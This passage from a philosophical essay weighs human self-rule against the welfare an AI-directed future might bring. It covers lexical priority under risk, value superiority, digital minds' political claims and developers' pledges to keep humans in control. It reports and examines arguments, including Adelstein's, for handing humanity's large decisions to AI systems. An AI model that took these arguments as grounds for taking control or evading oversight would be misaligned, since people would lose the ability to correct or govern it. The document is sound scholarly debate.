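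Rawls accepts courts that can strike down laws, even though they give judges more power than other citizens. This suggests that unequal political power need not insult anyone. The comparison with denying some citizens the vote is helpful but loose. Citizens who are not judges still vote for the people who write the laws, and can campaign to amend the constitution that the judges interpret. Citizens without a vote have lost their usual means of changing the arrangement, and if the reason is that people like them are too ignorant to vote well, their self-respect would probably suffer.

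Defenders of democracy can also reply that crowds are often wiser than their members. According to Condorcet's jury theorem, if 1,001 people vote independently and each has a 55% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 99.9% of the time. But if each has a 45% chance, that falls to about 0.1%. Porter and Gibbons think voters probably have less than a 50% chance of being right on many important issues, including existential risk, and that the safest option is often not on the ballot.

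Constitutional protections within a democracy might be enough to address existential risk. Porter and Gibbons doubt it, because existing democracies have very different constitutions and most do almost nothing about existential risk. This is weak evidence, since hardly any of those constitutions were written with such risks in mind. Porter and Gibbons also concede that most existing non-democracies would have been terribly underprepared for a pandemic much deadlier than COVID-19.

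The experiments pose a greater difficulty. Researchers cannot compare political systems by waiting to see which ones let humanity die, so they would have to judge each system by how well it handles other complicated, long-term problems. People would also have to be able to end an experiment that went badly. Porter and Gibbons define existential catastrophe to include inescapable oppression, and an equal vote is one of the main protections against such oppression. The parties' fear of catastrophe therefore gives them some reason to keep the requirement, or at least to allow only experiments that a later vote could end.

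### Liberty against survival

Even if Porter and Gibbons are right, they have weighed liberty against survival, not against extra welfare. They say the parties would want to protect each citizen's life and moral powers, not to maximise total well-being. On Ord's estimate, a political system that halved existential risk would raise everyone's chance of avoiding a catastrophe this century by about eight percentage points. That is a very large benefit to each person, and it would be just as large if no one were born after them.

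Rawls allows an unequal liberty only if it benefits the people with less liberty and they could accept it in return for greater protection of their other liberties and fundamental interests. A much better chance of survival could meet this test, but making 10²⁴ good lives 1% better could not, because extra welfare doesn't protect anyone's other liberties, even if it goes to the same people who lose their say.

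Political experimentalism could also leave humanity in charge. If an assembly chosen by lot replaced elections, most citizens would lose their vote, but humans would still decide humanity's future. Government by AI would be a much larger change. It might also violate fair equality of opportunity, a principle Porter and Gibbons keep, because no citizen could ever compete for an office that an AI held permanently.

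The conflict between liberty and survival does reveal a problem for strict rankings. Rawls ranks basic needs lexically above liberty, and extinction would leave no one's needs met. Read strictly, this ranking would justify taking away everyone's vote if doing so reduced the risk of extinction by one part in 10²⁰. Porter and Gibbons avoid this by treating existential risk as one weighty reason among several. But someone who ranks self-rule lexically above welfare faces the same problem, because nobody can be certain how any policy will affect self-rule.

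### When a tiny chance decides everything

Michael Smith and Frank Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, raised the problem for absolute moral rules. In their example, a skier is about to kill several people, perhaps on purpose, and the only way to save them is to shoot the skier. Anyone who holds that killing an innocent person is always wrong must say how sure the rescuer has to be that the skier is guilty. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, extends the problem to every view that gives one value lexical priority over another.

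A believer in lexical priority might say that any chance of losing the higher value matters more than any amount of the lower one. Suppose one plan has a 50% chance of keeping self-rule and gives 10²⁴ people good lives. Another plan raises that chance by 10⁻²⁰, roughly the chance of guessing 66 coin tosses in a row, but makes those people's lives barely worth living. On this view, the second plan is better. Almost any policy might change the chance of keeping self-rule by that much, so welfare would matter only when two policies had exactly the same chance of keeping it.

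Huemer gives a similar example about art. If masterpieces have lexical priority over ordinary comforts, donors should spend everything on training artists and nothing on improving the lives of people whose lives are barely worth living. Nearly anyone has some chance of producing a masterpiece, so there would always be someone else to train. A government that gave self-rule the same priority would have to devote every spare resource to reducing the chance of losing it.

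This reverses the swamping argument, letting a chance too small to notice decide the matter instead of a gain too small to notice. Someone who finds one implausible should be uneasy about the other. Lexical priority might not even favour human control. Humans could also lose their self-rule to a dictator or through extinction, and if handing most decisions to AI reduced the overall probability of a permanent loss by 10⁻²⁰, lexical priority would require doing so.

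Alternatively, self-rule could take priority only when people are certain to lose it. That priority would never apply, because even after a hand-off designed to be permanent, the AI systems could fail and humans could regain control. Huemer makes the same point about art, noting that no donation is certain to produce a masterpiece.

A more natural position is that self-rule takes priority once the chance of losing it exceeds some level, such as 1%. This has odd results when choices are combined. Two policies that each carry an independent 0.6% risk would each be permissible if their benefits were large enough. Together they carry a risk of about 1.2%, so adopting both would be forbidden. Huemer objects that if it is right to do each of two things whether or not you do the other, it should be right to do both.

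The problem has practical consequences for self-rule. If people delegated a hundred decisions to AI, each with an independent 0.9% chance of ending self-rule, they would obey the limit every time and still have about a 60% chance of losing self-rule. The ranking would permit the same gradual loss that a side constraint fails to prevent.

### Repairing the ranking

Huemer uses criminal trials to show that the obvious remedy, counting all the risks together, quickly becomes too strict. His example is a rule that absolutely forbids punishment when the risk of punishing an innocent person exceeds a certain level. Even if courts convicted only when the risk in each trial was a thousandth of that level, they would almost certainly punish someone innocent over millions of trials, so counting the risks together would forbid nearly any system of criminal justice in a large society.

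The same thing would happen over a long future. If humanity could accept a total risk of 1%, and each century added a risk of one in a million, humanity would reach the limit in about 10,000 centuries. A reckless generation could use up the whole 1% and leave none for later generations. If each generation counted only its own risks, every generation could obey the rule while the total rose towards certainty. Huemer finds a similar problem with juries, whose standard of proof would depend on how many risky convictions they or other juries had already made.

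Another repair limits the risk to each individual, so that courts may operate as long as no particular person is too likely to suffer wrongful punishment. Huemer replies with the case of a soldier who can end a war and save many lives either by shooting one person, who has a 10.1% chance of being innocent, or by destroying one of ten cities at random, each with a million innocent inhabitants. If the limit is 10% per person, the soldier should destroy a city, because each inhabitant has only a 10% chance of being killed. This repair would not help self-rule anyway, because everyone would lose it together, so the risk to each person is the same as the risk to humanity.

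Martin Smith, in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, examines the idea of ignoring very small risks. He starts with an example in which a friend has a headache, and a short drive to buy painkillers carries a tiny risk of killing someone. If preventing deaths has lexical priority over preventing headaches, you should never make the drive. But you can make it if you discard every outcome whose probability is below a certain threshold before comparing the rest by deaths and then by headaches.

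But the result depends on how finely you divide the outcomes. Suppose you pick a pill for your friend from a pile of ten million, ten of which are poisoned, and you ignore any risk below one in five million. The chance of picking a poisoned pill is one in a million, which is too high to ignore. But the chance of picking any particular poisoned pill is only one in ten million, so if you list the ten possibilities separately, you can ignore them all. If you also list every safe pill separately, you ignore every possible outcome and have nothing left to compare. You can divide the loss of self-rule just as easily, since it could happen in countless ways and on any day of the next million years.

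Smith proposes ignoring outcomes that are abnormal, rather than those that are improbable. An outcome is abnormal if it would require special explanation. A sober driver's fatal accident on a short trip would require one, such as brake failure, but choosing a poisoned pill from a pile that contains some would not. Dividing the outcome into less probable ones no longer lets us ignore it, because choosing one particular poisoned pill needs no special explanation either.

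This handles the 10⁻²⁰ cases well. If buying a neighbour lunch led to the end of human self-rule, the explanation would have to be extraordinary, so people can ignore the possibility. If developers knew that their training methods often produced AI systems with hidden aims, a takeover would need much less explanation, and people could not ignore the risk even if they thought it unlikely.

But abnormality has its own problems. If only one of the ten million pills were poisoned, choosing it would still need no special explanation, so you couldn't ignore the risk and would have to leave your friend with the headache. Abnormal events also become likely when they have enough opportunities to happen. Suppose that in each century for a million years, there is an independent one in 10,000 chance that some bizarre breakdown will end self-rule. The chance of at least one breakdown is then about 63%.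 In Smith's system, however, the possibility that one of several events will happen is exactly as abnormal as the least abnormal of them. If each breakdown is abnormal enough to ignore, so is the 63% chance that at least one will occur, which should trouble anyone who wants to protect self-rule for that long.

Huemer prefers to drop lexical priority and give every reason a finite weight. If the certain loss of self-rule has weight P, a chance p of losing it has weight p × P, so a 10⁻²⁰ chance barely matters. This handles risk smoothly, and P can be large enough that only extreme circumstances outweigh it. But astronomical stakes are extreme circumstances, so they can outweigh any finite P, as the swamping argument claims.

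### Small steps from self-rule to comfort

A different objection applies even when people know exactly what will happen. In one possible century, humans make every large decision. In the next, they make 99% of them, then 98%, and so on, down to a comfortable century in which AI makes them all. No single step seems to matter much. If enough centuries at each level could make up for one century at the level above, it seems enough comfortable centuries under AI could make up for a century of complete self-rule.

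Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2015), in *Value Superiority*, identify a gap in this reasoning. They call one good strongly superior to another if a single unit of it is better than any amount of the other, and weakly superior if some larger amount of it is better than any amount of the other. They prove that the good at one end of a series can be strongly superior to the good at the other end even if no good in the series is strongly superior to its neighbour. The table applies their numerical example to three kinds of century, with each additional century of the same kind adding half as much value as the one before.

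| Kind of century | Value of one | Value of two | Value of three | Limit for any number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans make the large decisions | 5 | 7.5 | 8.75 | 10 |
| Humans and AI share them | 3 | 4.5 | 5.25 | 6 |
| AI makes them and people live comfortably | 2 | 3 | 3.5 | 4 |

One century of human decisions is better than any number of comfortable centuries under AI, because its value is 5 and the total value of the comfortable centuries has a limit of 4. Yet three shared centuries are better than one century of human decisions, and three comfortable centuries are better than one shared century. *Lexical views without abrupt breaks*, from the Center for Reducing Suffering, uses this result to defend the view that no amount of mild suffering can be as bad as the worst suffering, even if a series of small steps connects them.

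The defence has a drawback, because Arrhenius and Rabinowicz also prove that at least one step in any such series must involve weak superiority. In the table, two centuries of human decisions are better than any number of shared ones. In the longer series, some number of centuries in which humans make 43% of the decisions might be better than any number at 42%. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz offer two responses. People can decide that such a small difference could never have this effect and give up the superiority of self-rule, or they can accept that superiority does not require a radical difference in value. *Weak Superiority Collapses into Strong Superiority* challenges the distinction on which this defence relies. If weak superiority always implies strong superiority, one century at 43% would have to be better than any number at 42%, which is much harder to believe.

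The same jump appears if the value of each century does not depend on what accompanies it. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz call this independence, and the table violates it because a century is worth less when there have been others like it. This declining value also has strange results for self-rule. After ten centuries of human decisions, humanity would have gained 99.9% of the value that such centuries could ever provide. If the first comfortable century under AI would still add 2, humanity should hand over power at that point. A slower decline would only postpone the point at which it should do so.

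In *Deontological decision theory*, Barrington (2022) identifies a related problem. Given some modest assumptions, superiority conflicts with the principle that people can compare two outcomes without considering anyone whose life and welfare are the same in both. Whether humanity should give up self-rule might then depend on how many happy people lived in a distant galaxy that the decision could not affect. Martin Smith similarly objects to giving each additional headache less weight than the last, because doing so treats some people's welfare as less important than others'.

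Even so, this is the most promising way to rank self-rule above any amount of welfare, because it avoids the problem of tiny chances. If the value of welfare can never exceed 4 and self-rule is worth 5, no amount of welfare makes up for the certain loss of self-rule, but a very small gain in welfare makes up for a 10⁻²⁰ chance of losing it. But the ranking depends on a limit to the value of welfare, so it has all the difficulties that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe for such a limit.

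A defender of strict priority could instead accept an abrupt break and try to explain it. The obvious place for the break is the point at which humans can no longer overrule the AI, since humanity then stops ruling itself. But the ability to overrule the AI also comes in degrees. Reversing the hand-off might take a simple majority of voters, or 60%, or 90%, or all of them. The AI systems might be 99% likely to obey a vote to remove them, or 98%, and so on down to zero.

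Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2005), in *Value and Unacceptable Risk*, study small steps of this second kind. The philosopher Larry Temkin had argued that if chances of small improvements can compensate for risks of small losses, they can also compensate for risks of huge ones. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz find a mistake in his argument but provide a better proof, which assumes that "better than" is transitive and that people can substitute equally good options for one another. They think it is harder to say what follows from the proof. Someone who gives priority to self-rule would have to either reject one of the assumptions or refuse even some small and apparently reasonable risks.

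### Rankings stated by AI developers

In 2026, several AI developers published rankings that put human control first. These rankings resemble lexical priority, but the developers' reasons for them vary, and only some of those reasons would still apply if an AI were known to govern better than humans.

OpenAI comes closest to valuing self-rule for its own sake. In *People must remain in control of the future*, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, say that AI developers must preserve individual agency, freedom and humanity's control over its own future. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes them as saying they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender that control. They add that even if AI were perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our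 control". They are therefore concerned about more than an AI having the wrong aims, though they may also fear what an uncontrollable system would do.

They do not treat every risk to human control as decisive, since they want to keep building more capable AI. They propose limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, and these limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. In practice, this resembles giving human control priority only when the risk of losing it is high enough.

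Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct ranks human control above a model's capability, autonomy and task completion. Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* that the 37-page draft aims to keep meaningful human control over superintelligence and will guide models from 2027. In *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*, Gibson (2026) describes the code's core philosophy as the idea that people matter more. That idea could justify keeping people in charge, but it could also justify a benevolent AI ruler that always put people's interests first, so it does not settle whether people should decide for themselves when an AI would serve them better.

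In its constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude generally to put safety first when its aims conflict. Safety here means not undermining appropriate human oversight during the current phase of AI development. Anthropic's stated reason is that current models may be mistaken or have flawed values. This reason has little to do with the worth of self-rule, and like Heidari and Mohseni's case for human direction as a check on error, it would weaken as AI became more reliable.

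## Future people's freedom and procedural value that grows with population

People who treat self-rule as a side constraint, or rank it strictly above welfare, refuse to trade the two off on one scale. One can also accept a common scale and argue that self-rule is worth far more than the swamping argument assumes. That argument gives self-rule a fixed value, P, as if it were a single good that humanity enjoyed once. But India's independence in 1947 has also mattered to everyone born there since, because they have lived in a country that governs itself instead of one governed from London. If self-rule is good for each person who lives under it, its total value grows with the number of future people, just as total welfare does.

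### What later people would lose

In *The Freedom of Future People*, Schmidt (2023) argues that anyone who values freedom today has the same reasons to value it for people who live much later. He defends "long-term liberalism", the view that freedom should be a central goal of institutions, policies and social norms, and that we should often give especially heavy weight to their expected effects on freedom in the distant future. One of his examples is the German constitutional court's 2021 decision to overturn the government's climate bill. The bill left too much of the emissions cuts to later years, and the court held that the constitution also protects freedom over time.

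Schmidt measures freedom by the options a person can take up. People have more or less freedom depending on how many options they have and how good those options are. Much of freedom's value is like that of money, which is useful whatever its owner turns out to want. People's tastes change as they age, they choose careers better after trying a few, and they learn from neighbours who live differently. This will presumably be true of future people too, and some of it matters more over long periods, because a society has longer to use what it learns from a damaging experiment.

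These reasons apply to one person at a time, so the freedom of different people can be added up. For most of the article, Schmidt assumes that a future is better the more total freedom it contains, with extra weight for gains to people who have little freedom. A policy that affects the freedom of 10¹⁴ people then matters enormously, and even more if future people could be much freer than anyone is today, which Schmidt thinks is possible.

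This supports the idea that procedural value grows with population, but having many options is not the same as self-rule. Schmidt expects an AI takeover to be bad for freedom, but thinks that well-used AI could greatly increase it, for instance by relieving people of unwanted work. A benevolent AI that ended disease and drudgery might give people more options than any human government has. By Schmidt's measure, freedom could then count in favour of hand-off.

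Self-rule has more in common with freedom as the republican tradition of political philosophy describes it. As Schmidt and Barrett explain, republicans think that one person dominates another by having uncontrolled power to interfere with them, even without ever using it. The traditional example is a slave whose kind master lets him do almost anything he likes, but could withdraw that permission at any time. If humanity irreversibly handed control to AI systems, everyone would be in a similar position, however kind the systems were. Schmidt mostly sets this kind of freedom aside, but he and Barrett note that recent writers often treat it as a good that comes in degrees too. If so, it can be added up across lives in the same way.

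### When every life gains from self-rule

Let p be what self-rule is worth to each person who lives under it. If all N people gain p, then N × p replaces P in the swamping argument's formula. The AI-directed future is better whenever

N × g > N × p, which simplifies to g > p.

When the value of self-rule grows in proportion to population, as welfare does, the number of future lives affects how much the choice matters but not which option is better. Suppose self-rule is worth 2% of a good life to each person, or about nineteen months of an eighty-year life, and AI direction would improve the average life by 1%. With 10¹⁴ future lives, self-rule is worth 2 × 10¹² good lives and the welfare gap is worth 10¹², so human direction is better by 10¹² good lives. With 10²⁴ lives, it is better by 10²². If the percentages are swapped, AI direction is better by the same amounts.

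The comparison now depends on how much self-rule is worth per life, and its benefits are easy to count twice. If people are happier because nobody rules over them, that happiness can be added to p or subtracted from g, but not both. One could also treat self-rule as part of living well. It would then belong entirely to outcome value, and the AI-directed future would be better if g, minus the loss of self-rule, were above zero. Either way, a defender of hand-off has to show that the average person would gain more from AI direction than they lost by having no say.

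p is hard to estimate. People who fought for their country's independence often risked much more than nineteen months of life, but most of them were also fighting bad government, so we can't infer from their sacrifices how much they would have given up to be rid of a good one. By contrast, millions of people move for higher wages to countries where they cannot vote. They seem willing to give up having a say for a fairly ordinary gain. But most of them remain citizens of a country they could return to, and nobody could move away from a worldwide hand-off. Having a say might also matter more when the decisions are larger. We can't tell from this evidence whether p is 0.5% or 10%.

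The reply therefore works when the gap in welfare is tiny but not when it is enormous. Adelstein guesses that hand-off would make the future at least ten times as valuable. If all of that gain came from better lives, average welfare would be w under human direction and 10w under AI. Self-rule could then make up the difference only if p were greater than 9w, which means living under self-rule would have to be worth more than nine times as much as everything else in a person's life put together.

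More lives would have a similar effect. If the average life in both futures is worth one good life, and p is 2%, an AI-directed future with 3% more people is better than a human-directed one even if nobody in it is happier. This assumes there is a reason to create additional people who would live well. Schmidt distinguishes two ways of valuing freedom that have different implications for whether to create free people. If freedom is something to promote, there may be a reason to create people who would be very free. If it is something to respect in others, there is a reason not to create people who would have hardly any freedom, but no reason to create people who would be free.

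### Whether self-rule repeats

The new formula assumes that everyone in the human-directed future has a real say. Suppose instead that the present generation settled humanity's course irrevocably. Later people would live under human decisions that they had no part in making. The present generation would have as much unchecked power over them as an AI ruler would, and unlike the AI, that generation could never reconsider.

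Schmidt and Barrett report that some republicans think every generation dominates the next in this way, because it has uncontrolled power to shape their lives. The political theorist Ludvig Beckman disagrees, arguing that later people can change or repeal the laws they inherit. His answer works for taxes and voting systems, but less well for decisions that later people cannot undo, such as which species to let die out or what values to give the minds that will settle another galaxy.

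Let f be the fraction of future people who have a real say. The total value of self-rule is then N × f × p, and the AI-directed future is better when g exceeds f × p. If every generation can reopen the large decisions, f is 1. If only the ten billion people alive at the time of the settlement have a say, and 10¹⁴ people will live under it, f is 10⁻⁴. With p at 2%, g then needs to exceed only 2 × 10⁻⁶ of a good life, or about 84 minutes. In a future of 10²⁴ lives, the threshold falls to half a millionth of a second. Self-rule that happens only once has a fixed value, so the swamping argument still applies to it.

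This reply therefore works only if the human-directed future stays open. Schmidt gives several reasons for keeping it open that do not depend on the value of self-rule. Later people will want different things, will understand their own circumstances better than anyone could in advance, and will probably know more. But human control does not guarantee openness, because human governments can also fix their values in place, and Schmidt worries about dictators who would use AI to do so.

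An AI-directed future might also leave people some self-rule. The AI systems could set humanity's overall course while people kept electing their own local governments. The loss from hand-off is therefore the difference in self-rule between the two futures. Suppose full self-rule is worth 2% of a good life, but the average person under human direction gets only 1.5% because some generations live under dictators. If the average person under AI direction keeps 1%, each person loses 0.5% through hand-off, and a welfare gap of 1% is enough to justify it.

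Someone might also object that a vote is worth less in a very large population. One vote among 10¹⁴ has ten thousand times less influence than one among 10¹⁰. If humanity stays on Earth, this hardly matters, because the 10¹⁴ people are spread over ten thousand centuries and only about ten billion live in any one of them. But Newberry's estimate for biological people across the Milky Way is 10²⁵ lives per century. If a vote's value is proportional to its influence, doubling the electorate halves the value of self-rule to each voter, so the total for each generation stays the same whatever its size. Procedural value would then grow only with the number of generations, and in a crowded galaxy welfare would soon outweigh it.

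Real countries suggest that the value of self-rule does not shrink so quickly. India has more than 3,000 times as many people as Iceland, but hardly anyone thinks self-rule is worth 3,000 times less to each Indian than to each Icelander. Much of what people value about self-rule seems to be the standing it gives them. They have no master, and no fellow citizen has a greater say than they do, however large the electorate is.

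Distance might limit how much say each person has over the direction of a galactic civilization. Light takes about 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way, so its inhabitants could not debate a proposal and vote on it together within anyone's lifetime. They could govern themselves only in smaller communities, and few of them would have much influence over the whole. An AI that left those communities alone would therefore take little from them.

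Schmidt's Swamping Objection to his own view is that a value growing with population can also count against people alive now. If future freedom counts as much as present freedom, there is so much more of it that governments might sacrifice the freedom of the living to protect it. When p is 2%, the self-rule of ten billion living people is worth 2 × 10⁸ good lives. Raising the chance of self-rule for 10¹⁴ later people by 0.01 percentage points is worth the same. A larger increase would seem to justify a dictatorship today, or a period of AI guardianship, for the sake of self-rule itself.

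Schmidt answers that present and future freedom seldom conflict. Institutions tend to persist, so free ones today make free ones later more likely. The promise that a short dictatorship would lead to a free communist society was not fulfilled. Preventing a pandemic or a nuclear war also protects both present and future freedom. He adds that a longtermist theory can include constraints. The persistence of institutions makes imposing tyranny now for the sake of later freedom a very bad bet. But institutions only usually persist, and when 0.01 percentage points is enough to justify tyranny, an occasional exception would be enough too. Someone who wants to rule out such tyranny altogether has to appeal to a constraint, which will face the same difficulties about thresholds as a constraint against takeover.

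### One human among a quadrillion minds

So far, the people whose welfare counts and the people with a claim to self-rule have been the same N people. Digital minds could separate the two groups. Adelstein's case for hand-off uses Bostrom's figure of a quadrillion (10¹⁵) digital minds for every human. If that figure is even roughly right, people who think procedural value grows with population have to say whether it grows with the number of humans or the number of minds.

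Suppose only humans have a claim to rule themselves. The welfare gap then extends to every mind, while self-rule benefits one in a quadrillion. If C is the number of beings with a claim to a say and N is the number with welfare, the AI-directed future is better when

N × g > C × p, which simplifies to g > p × (C ÷ N).

If p is 2%, the gap must exceed 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ of a good life, or about fifty billionths of a second. Procedural value barely grows compared with the number of lives at stake.

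If digital minds instead have the same claim, keeping power with humans would deny self-rule to nearly everyone. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) describes Emma, an imagined digital mind whose psychology resembles that of an ordinary adult. She has to follow laws and social rules, but she cannot vote, own property or enter into contracts on her own behalf. The company that runs her does not let her form political opinions, in case they annoy its customers.

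Adelstein concludes that giving AIs more power would reduce total expected disenfranchisement, and he sees political rights for digital minds as a continuation of the liberal tradition. He also compares the result to how each generation gradually takes over from the last without anyone deciding to hand over power.

This is the strongest objection to the reply, because it uses the same premise that made procedural value grow. But it supports votes for digital minds, not rule by a few exceptionally wise AI systems. Emma would have no more say under such rulers than a human would. The table compares the arrangements for ten billion humans and 10²⁵ digital minds. It assumes that self-rule is worth 2% of a good life to anyone who has a say, however many others share it, and that only rule by wise AI systems improves welfare, by 1% for each mind.

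| Who makes the large decisions | Minds with a say | Value of self-rule, in good lives | Welfare gain, in good lives | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans alone | 10¹⁰ | 2 × 10⁸ | 0 | 2 × 10⁸ |
| A few wise AI systems | Almost none | Almost 0 | 10²³ | 10²³ |
| Humans and digital minds together | 10²⁵ | 2 × 10²³ | 0 | 2 × 10²³ |

Shared rule does best, and human rule does worst by far. Adelstein describes both alternatives to human rule as hand-off, although they might govern very differently. He would give critical decisions only to AIs that met his six conditions, but an electorate of 10²⁵ digital minds could include a great many with no interest in moral philosophy. That electorate might choose wise AIs to govern and keep the power to remove them, but it might also make many of the mistakes he expects from humans.

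### Who has a claim to a say

Whether digital minds would have a claim depends partly on what they are like. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, argue that an AI could have Rawls's two moral powers, one of which is a sense of justice, without having any feelings, and would then be a person entitled to full political rights. They do not think current systems qualify. Beckman and Jonas Hultin Rosenberg, however, in a paper from *Studies on the boundary problem in democratic theory* (Bowman 2022), require an AI to be sentient or conscious and also to be an agent, for instance by being able to comply with the law. They doubt that AIs will clearly meet both requirements.

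These standards could make C either smaller or larger than N. Digital minds that felt pleasure and pain but had no sense of justice would have welfare but no claim to vote, which is how most people think of animals. If nearly all digital minds were like this, humans could keep power without denying anyone self-rule, but the swamping argument would apply in full. If most of them were persons without feelings, there could be far more beings with a claim to self-rule than beings with welfare.

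Counting persons would be difficult in any case. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar point out that an artificial person could split into any number of identical copies and later merge them again. If every copy had a vote, a candidate could win an election by renting computers to run more copies. If all the copies shared one vote, it would be unclear whether a million of them gained p a million times or once. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think there may be no clear answer to how many people such a system contains, but the per-person formula requires one.

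Democratic theorists have two well-known rules for deciding who should have a say. One of them, the all-affected rule, includes everyone whose interests a decision affects. Warren, in *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle*, traces it to a maxim of Roman law, "what touches all must be approved by all". Digital minds would plainly qualify, since humanity's choices would determine how they lived, but so would a great many others. The political scientist Robert Dahl thought this was probably the best general rule available, but he worried about its consequences because it seemed to give Latin Americans a vote in United States elections.

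The rule has an even stranger result when it covers people who don't yet exist. In another paper from Bowman's collection, Arrhenius imagines that every possible future person has a guardian angel who votes for whatever is best for that person. The more the person has at stake, the more the angel's vote counts. If existing can be better for someone than never existing, these votes rank futures by their total welfare, as a utilitarian would. Enough people with barely good lives would outvote a smaller number with wonderful ones, and future people would sometimes "crowd out our influence" altogether.

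If the angels voted on hand-off and counted self-rule among the things that are good for people, they would choose AI direction whenever g exceeds p, provided the two futures contain equally many people. The per-person formula gives the same result, so even a perfectly inclusive procedure would not constrain that calculation as it was supposed to.

If, however, existence cannot be better or worse for anyone, a person who would exist in only one of the futures has nothing at stake in the choice. The angels then have no reason to prefer either future, and people alive today decide almost everything. This would let humans keep power without wronging digital minds that nobody has created yet. It would not justify excluding those minds once they exist, because they would then have as much at stake as anyone.

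Being affected by a decision may also not be enough to justify having a vote on it. Arrhenius considers someone whose life is seriously worse because a neighbour's reading disgusts them. Most people would still say that the neighbour alone should choose what to read. Likewise, a quadrillion digital minds that strongly disapproved of how humans lived on Earth might have no right to decide how those humans live, even if they had a right to help decide what happens in the rest of the galaxy.

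The all-subjected rule is narrower and gives a say to everyone who has to obey a decision. Emma qualifies because she has to obey the law. Minds that do not exist yet are harder to include because, as Beckman argues, they could repeal today's laws once they had votes. The rule also has problems with scope, since tourists have to obey the law too. Robert Goodin and Arrhenius examine several ways of defining who counts as subject to the law and reject them all. But neither rule gives humans a good reason to keep ruling digital persons who live among them and have no vote.

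Human voters may do so anyway. In *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), the median forecast of fifty experts was that 30% of citizens would support civil rights for digital minds beyond basic protection from harm. Voters would also have a reason for caution other than prejudice. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes a case for letting digital people own property, sign contracts and sue humans, but warns that some rights could make an AI takeover easier by giving digital people more legitimate power. Equal votes would give them that power at once. Humans would permanently make up only one in a quadrillion voters, and they could not vote to reverse the change.

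Separate constitutions might protect both humans and artificial persons. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar ask whether the two groups should share one political order or live as two peoples with an agreement between them, and leave the question open. Two peoples could each rule themselves, as long as neither had unchecked power over the other.

Another option is to avoid creating digital minds that would have a claim. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar cite a 2026 Future of Life Institute declaration that asks developers not to design AI systems that would deserve personhood, and report that a dozen American states have considered bills to deny AI systems legal personhood. Such a law would stop digital minds from voting, but in the two writers' view it could not remove the respect owed to any that were persons. Never creating such minds would wrong no one, and humans could govern themselves without governing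 anyone else. But if happy digital minds would make the future better, protecting human self-rule this way would mean giving up nearly all the good lives the future could have contained.

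## Experiments on whether the value of deciding grows with the stakes

Procedural value might grow with the importance of a decision as well as with the number of people who share in it. A say in whether a country goes to war seems worth far more than a say in where a group of friends eats dinner. If procedural value does grow with importance, the value of self-rule, P, has no fixed upper limit and would be largest in decisions with astronomical stakes. Anyone making the swamping argument would then have to compare two values that both grow with the stakes.

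### More power for those with more at stake

In *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that people's power over a decision should be proportional to their stakes in it. On their view, equal votes are a special case that suits national elections, where citizens have roughly comparable stakes. Feeling strongly about an issue does not by itself entitle anyone to more power. Angell and Huseby, in *The All Affected Principle*, also discuss how to weight votes, but they think this proposal faces serious objections and defend a different criterion, based on personal autonomy.

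Suppose a town is considering a road that would destroy one family's house and bring a little more traffic to nine others. If votes should be proportional to stakes, and losing the house matters 50 times as much as the traffic, the family should have 50 votes and each neighbour one. If everyone had a thousand times as much at stake, the votes would be divided the same way. So the principle determines how to divide power over a decision, but it doesn't imply that power over a larger decision is worth more.

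Leaving the family out of the vote seems a greater wrong than leaving out a neighbour, which suggests that a say is worth more to someone with more at stake. But the family also needs its votes to save the house. To find out whether the say itself is worth more, we need cases in which having a say doesn't change the result.

Susienka argues in *Bearing the Moral Weight* that handing high-stakes decisions to AI can degrade human dignity even if the AI always decides as human experts would. If an AI sentences a defendant to life in prison, and a good judge would have passed the same sentence, she thinks the defendant has still lost something. People owe one another recognition respect, the respect due to anyone simply as a human moral agent. In sentencing, this requires someone to understand what the sentence means for this particular life and to take responsibility for it. She doubts that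 AI can do this, because it lacks self-consciousness and does not share human vulnerability. Asking a judge to approve the AI's sentence may not help, since people under pressure to follow a system seldom overrule it.

Susienka also thinks that citizens who hand over such decisions may lose the ability to make hard choices about their society, and with it the sense that they are responsible for how it treats people. She concludes that there is a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, and that public debate should settle which ones.

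Susienka's argument is most convincing when the AI and the expert would make the same decision. If only the AI's treatment plan would save them, most patients would want it, and their doctor could still explain it with care. She does not say how much better an AI would have to be before people should give up a human decision. Her point about defendants and patients is also hard to extend to the distant future, because it depends on someone attending to a particular person. A human committee dividing up the galaxies would also have to treat future inhabitants as statistics. Her point about citizens applies better to self-rule, since handing the largest decisions to an AI would take away citizens' responsibility for them.

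### A game that puts a price on control

It is hard to measure how much people value deciding for its own sake, because people who keep control usually also expect better results. *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) describes an experiment designed to separate these two motives.

One player, the principal, starts with the right to run a project and can pass it to another player, the agent. Whoever runs the project chooses between two versions, one of which usually pays the principal more and the other the agent. That player also chooses an effort level from 0 to 100, which is the percentage chance that the project succeeds. More effort costs more points. Without knowing what effort the agent has chosen, the principal sets the minimum at which she would hand over the project, and the agent takes over only if the agent's effort meets it. If she chooses carefully,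 she will be indifferent between keeping the project and giving it to an agent who makes exactly the minimum effort.

In one of the games, success pays the principal 220 points under her preferred version and 190 under the agent's, while failure pays her 100 under either. A principal who cared only about her average earnings would choose an effort of 60, which costs 36 points. By keeping the project she would earn an average of

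0.6 × 220 + 0.4 × 100 − 36 = 136 points.

She would earn the same average by handing the project to an agent who made an effort of 40, since 0.4 × 190 + 0.6 × 100 is also 136. She should therefore demand an effort of 40. If she demands 60 instead, she will give up the project only for average earnings of 154 points, although keeping it earns her 136. Keeping control must be worth the other 18 points to her, or about 13% of what she earns by keeping the project.

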